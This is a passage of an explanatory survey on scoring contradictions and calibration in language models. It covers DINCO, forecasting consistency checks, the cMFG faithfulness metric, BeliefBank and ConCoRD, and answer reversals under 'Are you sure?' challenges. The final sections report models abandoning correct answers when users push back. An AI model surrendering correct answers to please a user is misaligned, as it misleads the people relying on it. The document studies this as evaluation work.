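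A related method uses rival answers to correct the model's confidence. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) suggest that mentioning a claim in a prompt raises a model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little information about the subject. For example, a model might give 60% to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Dividing each by their total of 120% reduces both to 50%.

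Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), has the model write several rival answers and state its confidence in each separately. An NLI classifier then gives each rival two weights, one that is lower for rivals that repeat each other and one that is lower for rivals that do not contradict the main answer. The table applies this method to the life expectancy question, using invented numbers.

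| Answer | Stated confidence | Weight for repetition | Weight for contradiction | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (main answer) | 0.90 | | | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Hong Kong, China | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Somewhere in Asia | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.70, so the corrected confidence in Japan is 0.90/1.70 = 0.53. If the total is below 1, DINCO keeps the original confidence. If it divided by the total in that case too, a model that gave its answer 0.40 and the rivals 0.10 in total would end up with a confidence of 0.80, even though the right answer might not be on the list.

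The correction assumes that mentioning a claim inflates confidence by the same factor for every rival answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea behind the correction on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with Qwen3-8B. The model's total confidence across ten candidate answers had a higher mean and median when its own answer was wrong than when it was right. High confidence in several rivals at once therefore seems to signal error, although the total also exceeded 1 for many questions the model answered correctly.

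The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with sampled confidence. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. Compared with the best alternative, DINCO reduced this error by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA, and by 0.055 on claims in written biographies. It also did better with ten calls to the model than sampled confidence did with 100. These results are for the combined method, so they do not show how much the division by rivals contributes.

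DINCO improves a confidence estimate, but the assessor should not use the corrected number to decide whether a contradiction is confident, because this introduces the same circularity that affects sampled confidence. The method reduces both A (0.95/1.90) and B (0.60/1.20) to 0.50. They differ in the size of the correction, which is 0.45 for A and 0.10 for B.

### Do incoherent models make worse forecasts?

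The Brier calculation proves that an incoherent pair contains an avoidable error, but not that models with more incoherent pairs are less accurate on other questions. Forecasting is a natural place to test for this link, because an assessor can check coherence immediately but may have to wait years for the outcomes.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed the approach for models whose answers people cannot easily verify. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with four kinds of check. For questions paired with their negations, they used the linear gap and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2, so A is a strong violation but B, at exactly 0.2, is not. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of these pairs and GPT-3.5-turbo in 52.6%. They also repeated identical questions and found that randomness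 accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations between paraphrases.

GPT-4 appeared to do much worse on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. It strongly violated the rule in 58.8% of cases. But the score for this check is the square root of the difference between two quantities that should be equal, so a difference of 0.04 is enough to reach the threshold of 0.2. The two percentages therefore can't show which rule GPT-4 broke more seriously.

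Paleka and colleagues designed their metrics to solve this problem by using the same unit for every check. They count a violation if the arbitrage metric is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value when the Republicans and Democrats are given probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 of winning the US presidential election, a combined 110%. Pair C just passes, at 0.009, but it fails under the frequentist metric, scoring 0.134 against a limit of 0.129. An assessor with many pairs like C should therefore expect the number of violations to depend on the choice of metric.

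The researchers applied ten checks to forecasts by models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Some questions came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers could compare incoherence with accuracy. The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score for some of the checks. A positive number means that more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

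| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P have the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | The probability of P times that of Q given P equals that of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

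The conditional check tracked accuracy well on both sets. The negation result gives weaker support for using contradictions as a sign of inaccuracy, because the correlation was positive on one set and negative on the other. The sample was small, with at most 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt left after the researchers excluded any that did worse than guessing. With 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.85, and one of −0.36 with a true value of zero.

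Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation also reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. They found that error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations were only slightly higher for the combined arbitrage metric, but considerably higher for the combined frequentist metric, at 0.85 and 0.66.

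The conditional check may be more informative than the negation check. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. These include the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but not the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the model would answer 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that such a model fails were also the three with the highest correlations. An assessor can therefore learn more by adding some conditional questions to the pairs of opposites.

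Coherence on one check may not carry over to others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which cut strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own incoherence on selected checks, but neither its accuracy nor its coherence on the other checks reliably improved.

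### A stronger correlation in stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a much closer link. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability of various results on the next day. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as a rise of any size or a large move in either direction. The models answered each question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

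A program then searched for the set of bets on those 14 events with the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This can find conflicts among three or more answers even when no two of them conflict. In one such case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a bettor could buy a ticket on each, sell a ticket on the combined event and keep 0.0334, or 0.0111 per ticket.

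Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Assigning a probability of 0.70 to each of two opposite statements would give a profit of 0.20. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Profit also distinguished the models better. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

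Part of this correlation is built in, because incoherent probabilities have worse Brier scores by definition. If the Brier scores cover the same 14 events, the arithmetic used for pairs implies that a profit of 0.199 adds at least 0.003 to the average score. That is about 15% of the range between the best and worst models, and the true share could be larger. The correlation also depends on the subject. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so a model can do well by sticking to historical frequencies, which are coherent. On the questions Paleka and colleagues used, accuracy probably depended more on knowledge of politics and current events, which a model can lack without being incoherent.

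The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that more coherent models tend to be more accurate on questions of this kind. It doesn't establish that a low contradiction score predicts accuracy on medical or legal questions. Several of the models may have learned about the period from their training data, which could have improved their accuracy without improving their coherence.

Adding events to the set can raise the maximum profit but never lower it, so scores are comparable only between models that answered the same questions. Rounding can also produce a profit, which Andrews and Sarkar limited to 0.00005 by asking for four decimal places. If a model gives whole percentages, rounding alone can produce a profit of 0.005 on a pair of opposites, more than double GPT-OSS-120B's average.

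### How irrelevant details change the score

Andrews and Sarkar also repeated the questions with short personal notes added to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", but only for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the notes significantly increased its incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Because the baseline was so low, even a tenfold increase gives a profit of only around 0.02, the same as for a pair of opposites at 0.52 each. But that would be enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

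One of the largest increases came from a note giving the user's gut feeling as a probability of around 70%. The same note accompanied every event, so the user in effect claimed 70% for an event in one session and 70% for its opposite in another. A model that gave some weight to the user's opinion would become incoherent because the user's claims were. Mentioning the phone battery, or that the user had drunk coffee that morning, also raised incoherence significantly, and those effects are harder to excuse.

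Relevant information could increase incoherence too. Adding a news headline about the company increased it greatly, whereas adding a table of past frequencies reduced it. The table gave the model a coherent set of numbers to start from, while a headline probably affected its answers to some questions more than others.

Across five runs, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt made the most difference, almost eliminating the incoherence. This is another reason to ask about P and not-P in separate sessions.

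The scores don't depend on the outcomes, so the assessor can use questions that nobody can answer yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day's return.

### When the model always sounds certain

A model can pass some coherence checks easily by giving every answer a high probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with a set of tests called C1. They start from the point that calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 0.70 both to each answer and to its opposite is perfectly calibrated on its answers but incoherent on every pair.

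Researchers tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking with three measures of confidence: a stated probability, P(True), and sampled confidence based on 16 answers. One test used questions with two steps, such as asking for the birthplace of a film's director. The model answered the full question and then an easier version that supplied the result of the first step, here the director's name. Anyone who can answer the full question correctly can also answer the easier one, so the model's confidence should not be higher on the full question than on the easier one.

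Sampled confidence broke this rule on 31.0% of questions. The self-reported measures had a violation rate of 4.9%, but they looked much more coherent only because they were almost always close to 1, and a model that gives 0.99 for both versions cannot break the rule.

The researchers added up the model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same SimpleQA question. The total should be 1, but the self-reports were off by an average of 5.06 for stated probabilities and 4.13 for P(True). About six incompatible answers with a confidence near 1 each would produce a deviation of 5.06, and at most one of them can be right. Pair A shows the same contradiction on a smaller scale. Sampled confidence had no deviation, but only because the shares of a set of answers always add up to 1.

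The 31% figure probably overstates how often the model was incoherent, because even a small difference counts as a violation and 16 samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. A model that gave its main answer 80% of the time to both versions of a question would be coherent, but random variation would make the full question look more certain in about 41% of cases. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are real because a separate measure, sensitivity to rewording, increased as they collected more samples, but that increase doesn't rule out random error in this test. An assessor could estimate the error by collecting two sets of 16 answers to the same question and counting how often the first set looks more certain than the second.

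Sampled confidence still identified this model's errors better than the self-reports did, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.559 for stated probabilities and 0.596 for P(True). A good score on the two-step test is therefore not a reason to prefer one measure of confidence over another.

Checks that compare a question with its opposite can catch models that pass the two-step and paraphrase checks. For example, a model that always outputs 0.99 passes both, but its probabilities for P and not-P add up to 1.98 instead of 1. A model that always outputs 0.50 passes the opposite check but fails the conditional one. An assessor who runs all of these checks on the same model can catch both strategies.

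## Scoring contradictions between statements in words

Most chatbot answers contain no probabilities, so an assessor can't check whether the numbers for P and not-P add up to 1. The assessor can instead score how decisively each statement is worded, and repeat the question to see how often the model contradicts that statement. The scores below combine these two measurements, or extend them to sets of three or more statements.

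### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) propose a score for how well a model's wording matches its consistency in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They compare the decisiveness of an answer with its sampled confidence, which they measure as the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict it. The faithfulness of a single statement is 1 minus the gap between the two.

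Suppose a model names Japan as the place with the highest life expectancy, and 4 of 10 further answers contradict this, so its confidence is 0.6. If the first answer was "It's Japan", with a decisiveness of 1.0, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If the first answer was "It's probably Japan", with a decisiveness of 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the faithfulness is 0.9.

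For an answer containing n statements, the formula averages the gaps:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

A contradiction lowers this average less when the answer contains more statements. If the model adds nine flat statements that it never contradicts, the faithfulness of the unhedged answer rises from 0.60 to 0.96. An assessor who wants to penalise contradictions should therefore score the statement that answers the question separately.

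When a model never hedges, the average gap equals its contradiction rate, which is the chance that two randomly sampled answers conflict. If it answers "Japan" 60% of the time and "Hong Kong" 40%, the expected gap is 0.4 for "Japan" and 0.6 for "Hong Kong", so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Yona and colleagues take the first answer with randomness turned off, which would usually produce "Japan" and a gap of 0.4. This misses the larger gap for users who receive "Hong Kong", so it is better to score several first answers sampled at the temperature that users get.

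The circularity problem with sampled confidence doesn't arise here, since the wording supplies the measure of how confident each answer sounds.

The formula also penalises unnecessary hedges. If a model says "probably Japan" and no further answer contradicts it, the gap is 0.3, three times the gap when four answers contradict the same hedge. This penalty makes sense for judging whether hedges are informative, but a model that never contradicts itself shouldn't lose marks for contradiction. When scoring contradiction, it seems better to count the gap only if decisiveness exceeds confidence.

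The result also depends on how the assessor treats neutral answers, which neither support nor contradict the first one. Suppose that 4 of the 10 further answers contradict "Japan" and two are neutral. Yona and colleagues count neutral answers as agreement, which gives a confidence of 0.6. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts each one as half a contradiction, which gives 0.5. The gap for a flat answer could therefore be 0.4 or 0.5 for the same set of answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses an NLI classifier and counts a contradiction only if the classifier gives it a higher probability than entailment and neutral combined.

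### Comparing models with different levels of consistency

Averaging faithfulness over many questions favours consistent models. A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its mean confidence, so it can score 0.9 even though its answers contain no warning about the remaining contradictions. To allow for this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

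A model that never hedges has a cMFG of 0.5, because its faithfulness ranges from about 0.95 in the most confident bin to 0.05 in the least confident and averages 0.5. Other models whose decisiveness and confidence are uncorrelated can score much higher, although *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes 0.5 as the score of such a model. If a model words every answer with the same decisiveness d, and its confidence covers the full range, its cMFG is 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2.

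| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Japan" | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "It's probably Japan" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "It might be Japan" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Adding the same hedge to every answer therefore raises the score from 0.50 to as much as 0.75, although readers still can't tell which answers the model would repeat. Choosing the decisiveness at random from the whole scale would give about 0.67. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore does not show that a model hedges in the right places, and most published scores fall in or below this range.

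Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models, which all scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without an instruction to hedge. With one, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about lesser-known people and works. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was weak even in the best cases.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. They tried four instructions to express uncertainty and reported the best result for each dataset, so the results in the second column below are somewhat optimistic.

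| Model | Average cMFG, no hedging instruction | Average cMFG, best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Across all 16 models, the averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best instruction. Always saying "probably" could score higher than all of them. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because Liu and colleagues changed the prompt used to score decisiveness. On 300 answers with added hedges, scores from their prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the earlier prompt.

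Some of the individual scores are also too low to fit the definition. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a cMFG of 0.00 on HaluEval, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 0.08 on a set of maths problems. If the model's confidence in a statement is 0.5, the gap between that confidence and the wording can't exceed 0.5. cMFG is averaged over ten equally wide bins of confidence, so it can't fall below about 0.2. The researchers may have left out empty bins, in which case the scores for different models cover different ranges of confidence. Without HaluEval, Gemini's average with no instruction would be 0.46 instead of 0.41. The same limit casts doubt on a second result, that a method for improving factual calibration cut cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.17.

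Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, also called MetaFaith. A language model writes a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that describes the model receiving it as good at judging its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On one dataset, this raised GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.75, and human judges preferred the new answers to those from a simple hedging instruction 83% of the time. When the researchers removed the description but kept the hedges, the score still rose to 0.69, so encouraging hedging alone produced about two thirds of the gain for this model. Since more hedging can raise cMFG even if the hedges are uninformative, the assessor should also check whether decisiveness rises with confidence across answers to different questions.

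Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes language models as still poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully, but cites encouraging results for reasoning models. It also points out that a model that hedges every answer equally gives the reader no signal, so the constant hedges in the table above are a useful comparison.

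Liu and Cohan correlated cMFG across datasets with the sampled confidence behind each hedging phrase. The correlation was −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash, −0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.21 for GPT-5, but 0.68 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The negative correlations may arise because those models also hedged on tasks where they repeated their answers reliably, and these unnecessary hedges lowered the score.

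### A problem with empty bins

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) criticises cMFG for penalising models that are never very unsure. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 and its wording matches perfectly, four bins have a faithfulness of 1 and the other six are empty. If each empty bin counts as 0.5, the model's cMFG is 0.70, lower than the 0.75 another model could get by saying "it might be" every time.

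The proposed replacement, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence the model has. It puts an equal number of answers in each bin and weights the bins by their width. The perfectly faithful model then scores 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies cMFG* to individual steps in the reasoning models write before answering.

However, the new version rewards consistent models more for constant hedging. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and it words every answer at a decisiveness of 0.8, the average gap between the two is 0.1, so cMFG* is 0.90. An assessor using either version should calculate the best score a constant hedge could achieve on the same answers and report how far the model's score exceeds it.

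A model can get a perfect score and still contradict itself often. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes training a model to add hedges that match its sampled confidence, without changing how often it gives each answer. After ideal training of this kind, a model that named Japan half the time and Hong Kong the other half would still do so, but it would hedge both answers. An assessor who wants to know how often a model contradicts itself therefore has to count contradictions separately.

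### A contradiction rate weighted by confidence

One way to account for both the number of contradictions and their wording is to weight each contradiction by the decisiveness of its two statements. This rate is an illustration, not a published standard. The assessor compares pairs of answers, removes the hedges to confirm which pairs conflict, and gives every pair a weight a × b, where a and b are the decisiveness of the two original statements. The numerator is the sum of the weights of the contradictory pairs.

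If decisiveness is the chance that a reader accepts a statement, the product of two answers' decisiveness scores is the chance that two independent readers, each shown a different answer, both accept what they read. The product is 0.90 for two statements at 0.95 and 0.36 for two at 0.60.

The score depends on whether the assessor divides by the number of pairs or by the total weight of all pairs, contradictory or not. The table compares four imaginary models, each with 100 pairs of answers, of which 10 are contradictory. "Flat" means that both statements in a pair have a decisiveness of 1.0, and "hedged" means that both have 0.6.

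| Model | 10 contradictory pairs | 90 other pairs | Divided by number of pairs | Divided by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | Flat | Flat | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Hedges everything | Hedged | Hedged | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| Hedges only contradictions | Hedged | Flat | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Hedges only the rest | Flat | Hedged | 0.100 | 0.236 |

When the denominator is the number of pairs, the model that hedges everything cuts its score by almost two thirds while contradicting itself as often as before, and it scores the same as the model that hedges only its contradictions. When the denominator is the total weight, hedging everything doesn't change the score, because it reduces the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A model can then lower its score through wording only by hedging contradictory pairs more than other pairs.

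The first version measures how many confident contradictions users see per pair. It gives a lower score to a model that hedges everything, which may be justified because first-person hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment with medical questions. But the lower score may overstate the benefit of hedging, because users could learn to ignore a hedge that appears in every answer. The second version measures what share of the model's confident output is contradictory, and is better for judging whether the model's confidence is informative. However, a model could score high because it hedges its correct answers too much, as in the last row. It seems best to report both versions, along with the unweighted rate of 10%.

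An easy set of questions lowers both versions of the score. If the assessor added 100 pairs of flat, consistent answers to simple arithmetic, both scores would fall for all four models. Comparisons between models therefore require the same questions and the same number of answers per question.

The product also penalises confidence only mildly. A statement that favours P should have a decisiveness of at least 0.5, so even the most cautious contradictory pair has a weight of 0.25. Two statements at 0.95 count only 2.5 times as much as two at 0.60. The assessor can widen the difference by first converting each decisiveness d to 2d − 1, so that 0.5 becomes 0. The weights are then 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20, the same as for the avoidable part of the Brier score. But this would magnify small errors in the judge's scores for moderate hedges. Mistakenly scoring two statements at 0.65 instead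 of 0.60 would more than double the weight, from 0.04 to 0.09.

### When three statements conflict

A rate based on pairs misses conflicts that appear only when three or more statements are taken together, such as the one among the three statements about Valium in an earlier example.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that repairs such conflicts. It stores each yes-or-no answer from a model with a weight based on the model's confidence, along with weighted rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A program then searches for the combination of true and false labels that minimises the total weight of the answers it overrules and the rules it breaks. For example, the model had said that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The program rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, including that a pine is a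 tree.

An assessor can use the size of the smallest repair as a penalty, without changing any of the answers. The table gives this penalty for two versions of the Valium example. The conflict follows from logic alone, so the repair cannot break the rule and must drop one of the statements.

| | All firm | One hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Valium is a benzodiazepine | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No benzodiazepine is addictive | 0.95 | 0.60 |
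| Valium is addictive | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cheapest repair, by weight | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cheapest repair, by log odds | 2.20 | 0.41 |

In the first column, the repair with the lowest penalty withdraws "Valium is addictive", which is true, and keeps the false statement about benzodiazepines. The penalty measures how strongly the model's statements conflict, but the repair does not show which statement is wrong.

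The last row comes from ConCoRD, a later method that Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) developed in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Its penalty for overruling a belief with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), apart from a tuning factor. The penalty is therefore zero for a belief at 0.5, which makes sense because the model has no preference. Under BeliefBank's weights it would be 0.5. The firm set's penalty is 5.4 times the hedged set's under ConCoRD, compared with 1.5 times under BeliefBank's simpler weights.

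ConCoRD also replaces handwritten rules with relations that an NLI classifier finds between answers. If the classifier gives a relation probability r, the penalty for breaking it is −ln(1 − r). Suppose two beliefs at 0.95 conflict and the classifier gives the contradiction a probability of 0.90. The penalty would be 2.94 for overruling a belief but only 2.30 for leaving the contradiction, so the program keeps both beliefs. At 0.98, the penalty for leaving the contradiction would be 3.91, and the program would overrule a belief instead. A reliability penalty based on these values would therefore partly reflect the classifier's confidence. An assessor who has confirmed the contradictions by hand can avoid this by treating each one as certain.

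Both methods made older question-answering models more accurate as well as more consistent. F1 rose from 69% to 86% when Kassner and colleagues applied the rules, and from 83% to 91% in a similar test of ConCoRD with the same type of model. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the classifier's relations with the handwritten rules, F1 reached only 86%. These gains show that consistency can help to correct errors, at least for simple facts about animals and plants. Neither study tested whether the amount of repair a model's answers need predicts its overall error rate.

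The penalty also depends heavily on the choice of rules. In one case, Kassner and colleagues' model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the program reversed the answer because several rules weakly supported the opposite. These rules linked catching mice and having tails to being a cat, and together they outweighed the stronger evidence against it. If an assessor includes several rules with nearly the same meaning, a single conflict can count several times. The assessor should therefore remove near-duplicates and then use the same rules for all models.

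BeliefBank's published consistency score is the unweighted share of applicable rules that the model follows. A rule applies only if the model accepts its first part, so a model that rejected every statement would break none of the rules of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail". To discourage this, the researchers added reverse rules, such as that anything with a tail must be a dog, a cat or another animal on a list.

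Mutually exclusive answers are a simple case for testing newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in the four options of multiple-choice questions, which should total 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the confidence measure. When it presented the options as the user's answers, the range was 135% to 243%. A total of 315% averages 0.79 per option. If all four options had that confidence, at least three would have to be rejected, for a penalty of about 2.36 in BeliefBank's weights. An assessor should present all answers as coming from the same party, or the penalty may change for reasons unrelated to the facts.

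### Finding contradictions in a set of comparisons

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to score larger sets of statements. They asked 12 models to compare every pair of items in a set, for example to say which of two historical figures came first. They asked about each pair in both directions, so a set of 20 items produced 380 answers.

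The graph method draws an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. If the answers are consistent, the items can be arranged in a line with every arrow pointing forward. A loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, makes this impossible. The method puts the items in an approximate order, counts the arrows that point backward, and divides this count by half the total number of arrows, which is 190 for 20 items. A model that answered "before" to every question would score 100%, because exactly half of its arrows would point backward in any order.

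The energy method gives each item a position x on a number line. An answer that i comes before j receives a penalty of max(0, 1 + x_i − x_j), which is zero only if j is at least 1 further along. The energy is the sum of these penalties, and a computer adjusts the positions to reduce it. It can reach zero if the answers are consistent, but a loop of three always adds at least 3 because the differences in position cancel out. The researchers then count the answers that conflict with the resulting order. The table gives some of the inconsistency scores for works of art and recent public figures.

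| Model | Art, graph | Art, energy | Recent figures, graph | Recent figures, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 19.0% | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 45.3% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 56.4% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 112.1% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.982 between the two methods and take it as confirmation that both work. But a high correlation doesn't mean the scores agree, and for Llama 3 8B on works of art, one is almost twice the other. Any order of the items gives an upper limit on the smallest number of backward arrows, so the lower of the two scores is always closer to the true value. The score of 112.1% shows that the energy method found a poor order. If all 380 answers are in the count, reversing the order would have reduced the score to about 88%.

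The models in this study are no longer current, but the approach suits questions about dates, sizes or distances, where asking for every comparison is easy. However, it treats all answers as equally confident. An assessor could account for confidence by weighting each arrow by the decisiveness of the answer, then finding the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose reversal would remove every loop. Suppose that two answers in a loop of three have a decisiveness of 0.95 and the third has 0.60. The assessor would reverse the third arrow, whose weight is 0.60 out of a total of 2.50, or 24%. If all three answers were equally decisive, the share would be 33%, even if the model hedged them all at 0.60. As before, dividing by the total weight prevents a model from lowering its score by hedging everything.

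## Scoring reversals within a conversation

Within a conversation, a model may have good reason to change its answer, whereas in separate sessions it has no earlier statement to withdraw. Suppose a model says that Japan has the highest life expectancy, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model replies "Hong Kong". This conflict could have arisen in three ways. The model may have found a mistake and corrected it. It may have given up a right answer only because the user expressed doubt. Or it may have named Hong Kong without withdrawing Japan, which leaves the user with two incompatible claims. If the assessor penalises every conflict equally, a model loses marks for correcting its own errors.

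### Which changes to penalise

An assessor who knows the right answer can easily tell most of these cases apart. The table applies to cases where the user's challenge contained no new information.

| First answer | Second answer | Reversal penalty | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None | A large fall in confidence is worth recording |
| Right | Wrong (surrender) | Yes | Rises with confidence in either answer |
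| Wrong | Right (correction) | None | High confidence in the first answer counts against calibration |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | None | Higher confidence after the challenge counts against calibration |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Yes | Rises with confidence in either answer |

A wrong answer already lowers the model's accuracy, so penalising the model for persisting in it would count the same error twice. For the two penalised cases, the assessor can reuse the earlier weight for contradictions, which is the product of the two confidences. A model that switches from a right answer at 0.95 confidence to a wrong one at 0.90 gets a penalty of 0.86, while a model that moves from 0.60 to 0.55 gets 0.33.

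If the model changes its answer without withdrawing the first, both answers still count as its claims. The assessor should score this as an ordinary contradiction, even if the second answer is right.

Some replies fall between holding firm and reversing. *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses five grades of reply, from keeping the original view to fully adopting the user's. Under the rule for hedged statements, only the last two grades are reversals, because they favour the user's side, and a neutral reply is a loss of confidence.

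The choice of confidence measure also matters. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence a model states reflects its commitment to an answer, while its next-word probabilities are a better guide to whether the answer is correct. If a model changes its answer after a challenge and states 95% confidence, that figure is therefore better evidence of how the reply will look to a user than of whether the change was justified.

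### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

The FlipFlop experiment was an early large test of how models respond when their answers are challenged. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and then challenged each answer in one of five ways. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

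All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but not by enough to raise their accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell 6.4 points because about 88% of its first answers had been right. The wording of the challenge also made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 23.5% of answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%.

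These models are long out of date. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, February 2026) applies a similar test to newer ones. Its Certainty Robustness Benchmark uses 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit overlap with models' training data. After the model's first answer, the conversation splits into three separate versions. The user asks "Are you sure?" in one, says "You are wrong!" in another, and asks for the model's confidence from 1 to 100 in the third. Because the versions are separate, the request for a number can't affect how the model responds to a challenge.

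The researchers checked the answers by hand without knowing which model had produced them. The table shows how many right answers each model lost and how many wrong ones it corrected.

| Model | "Are you sure?": lost | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": lost | "You are wrong!": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
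| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
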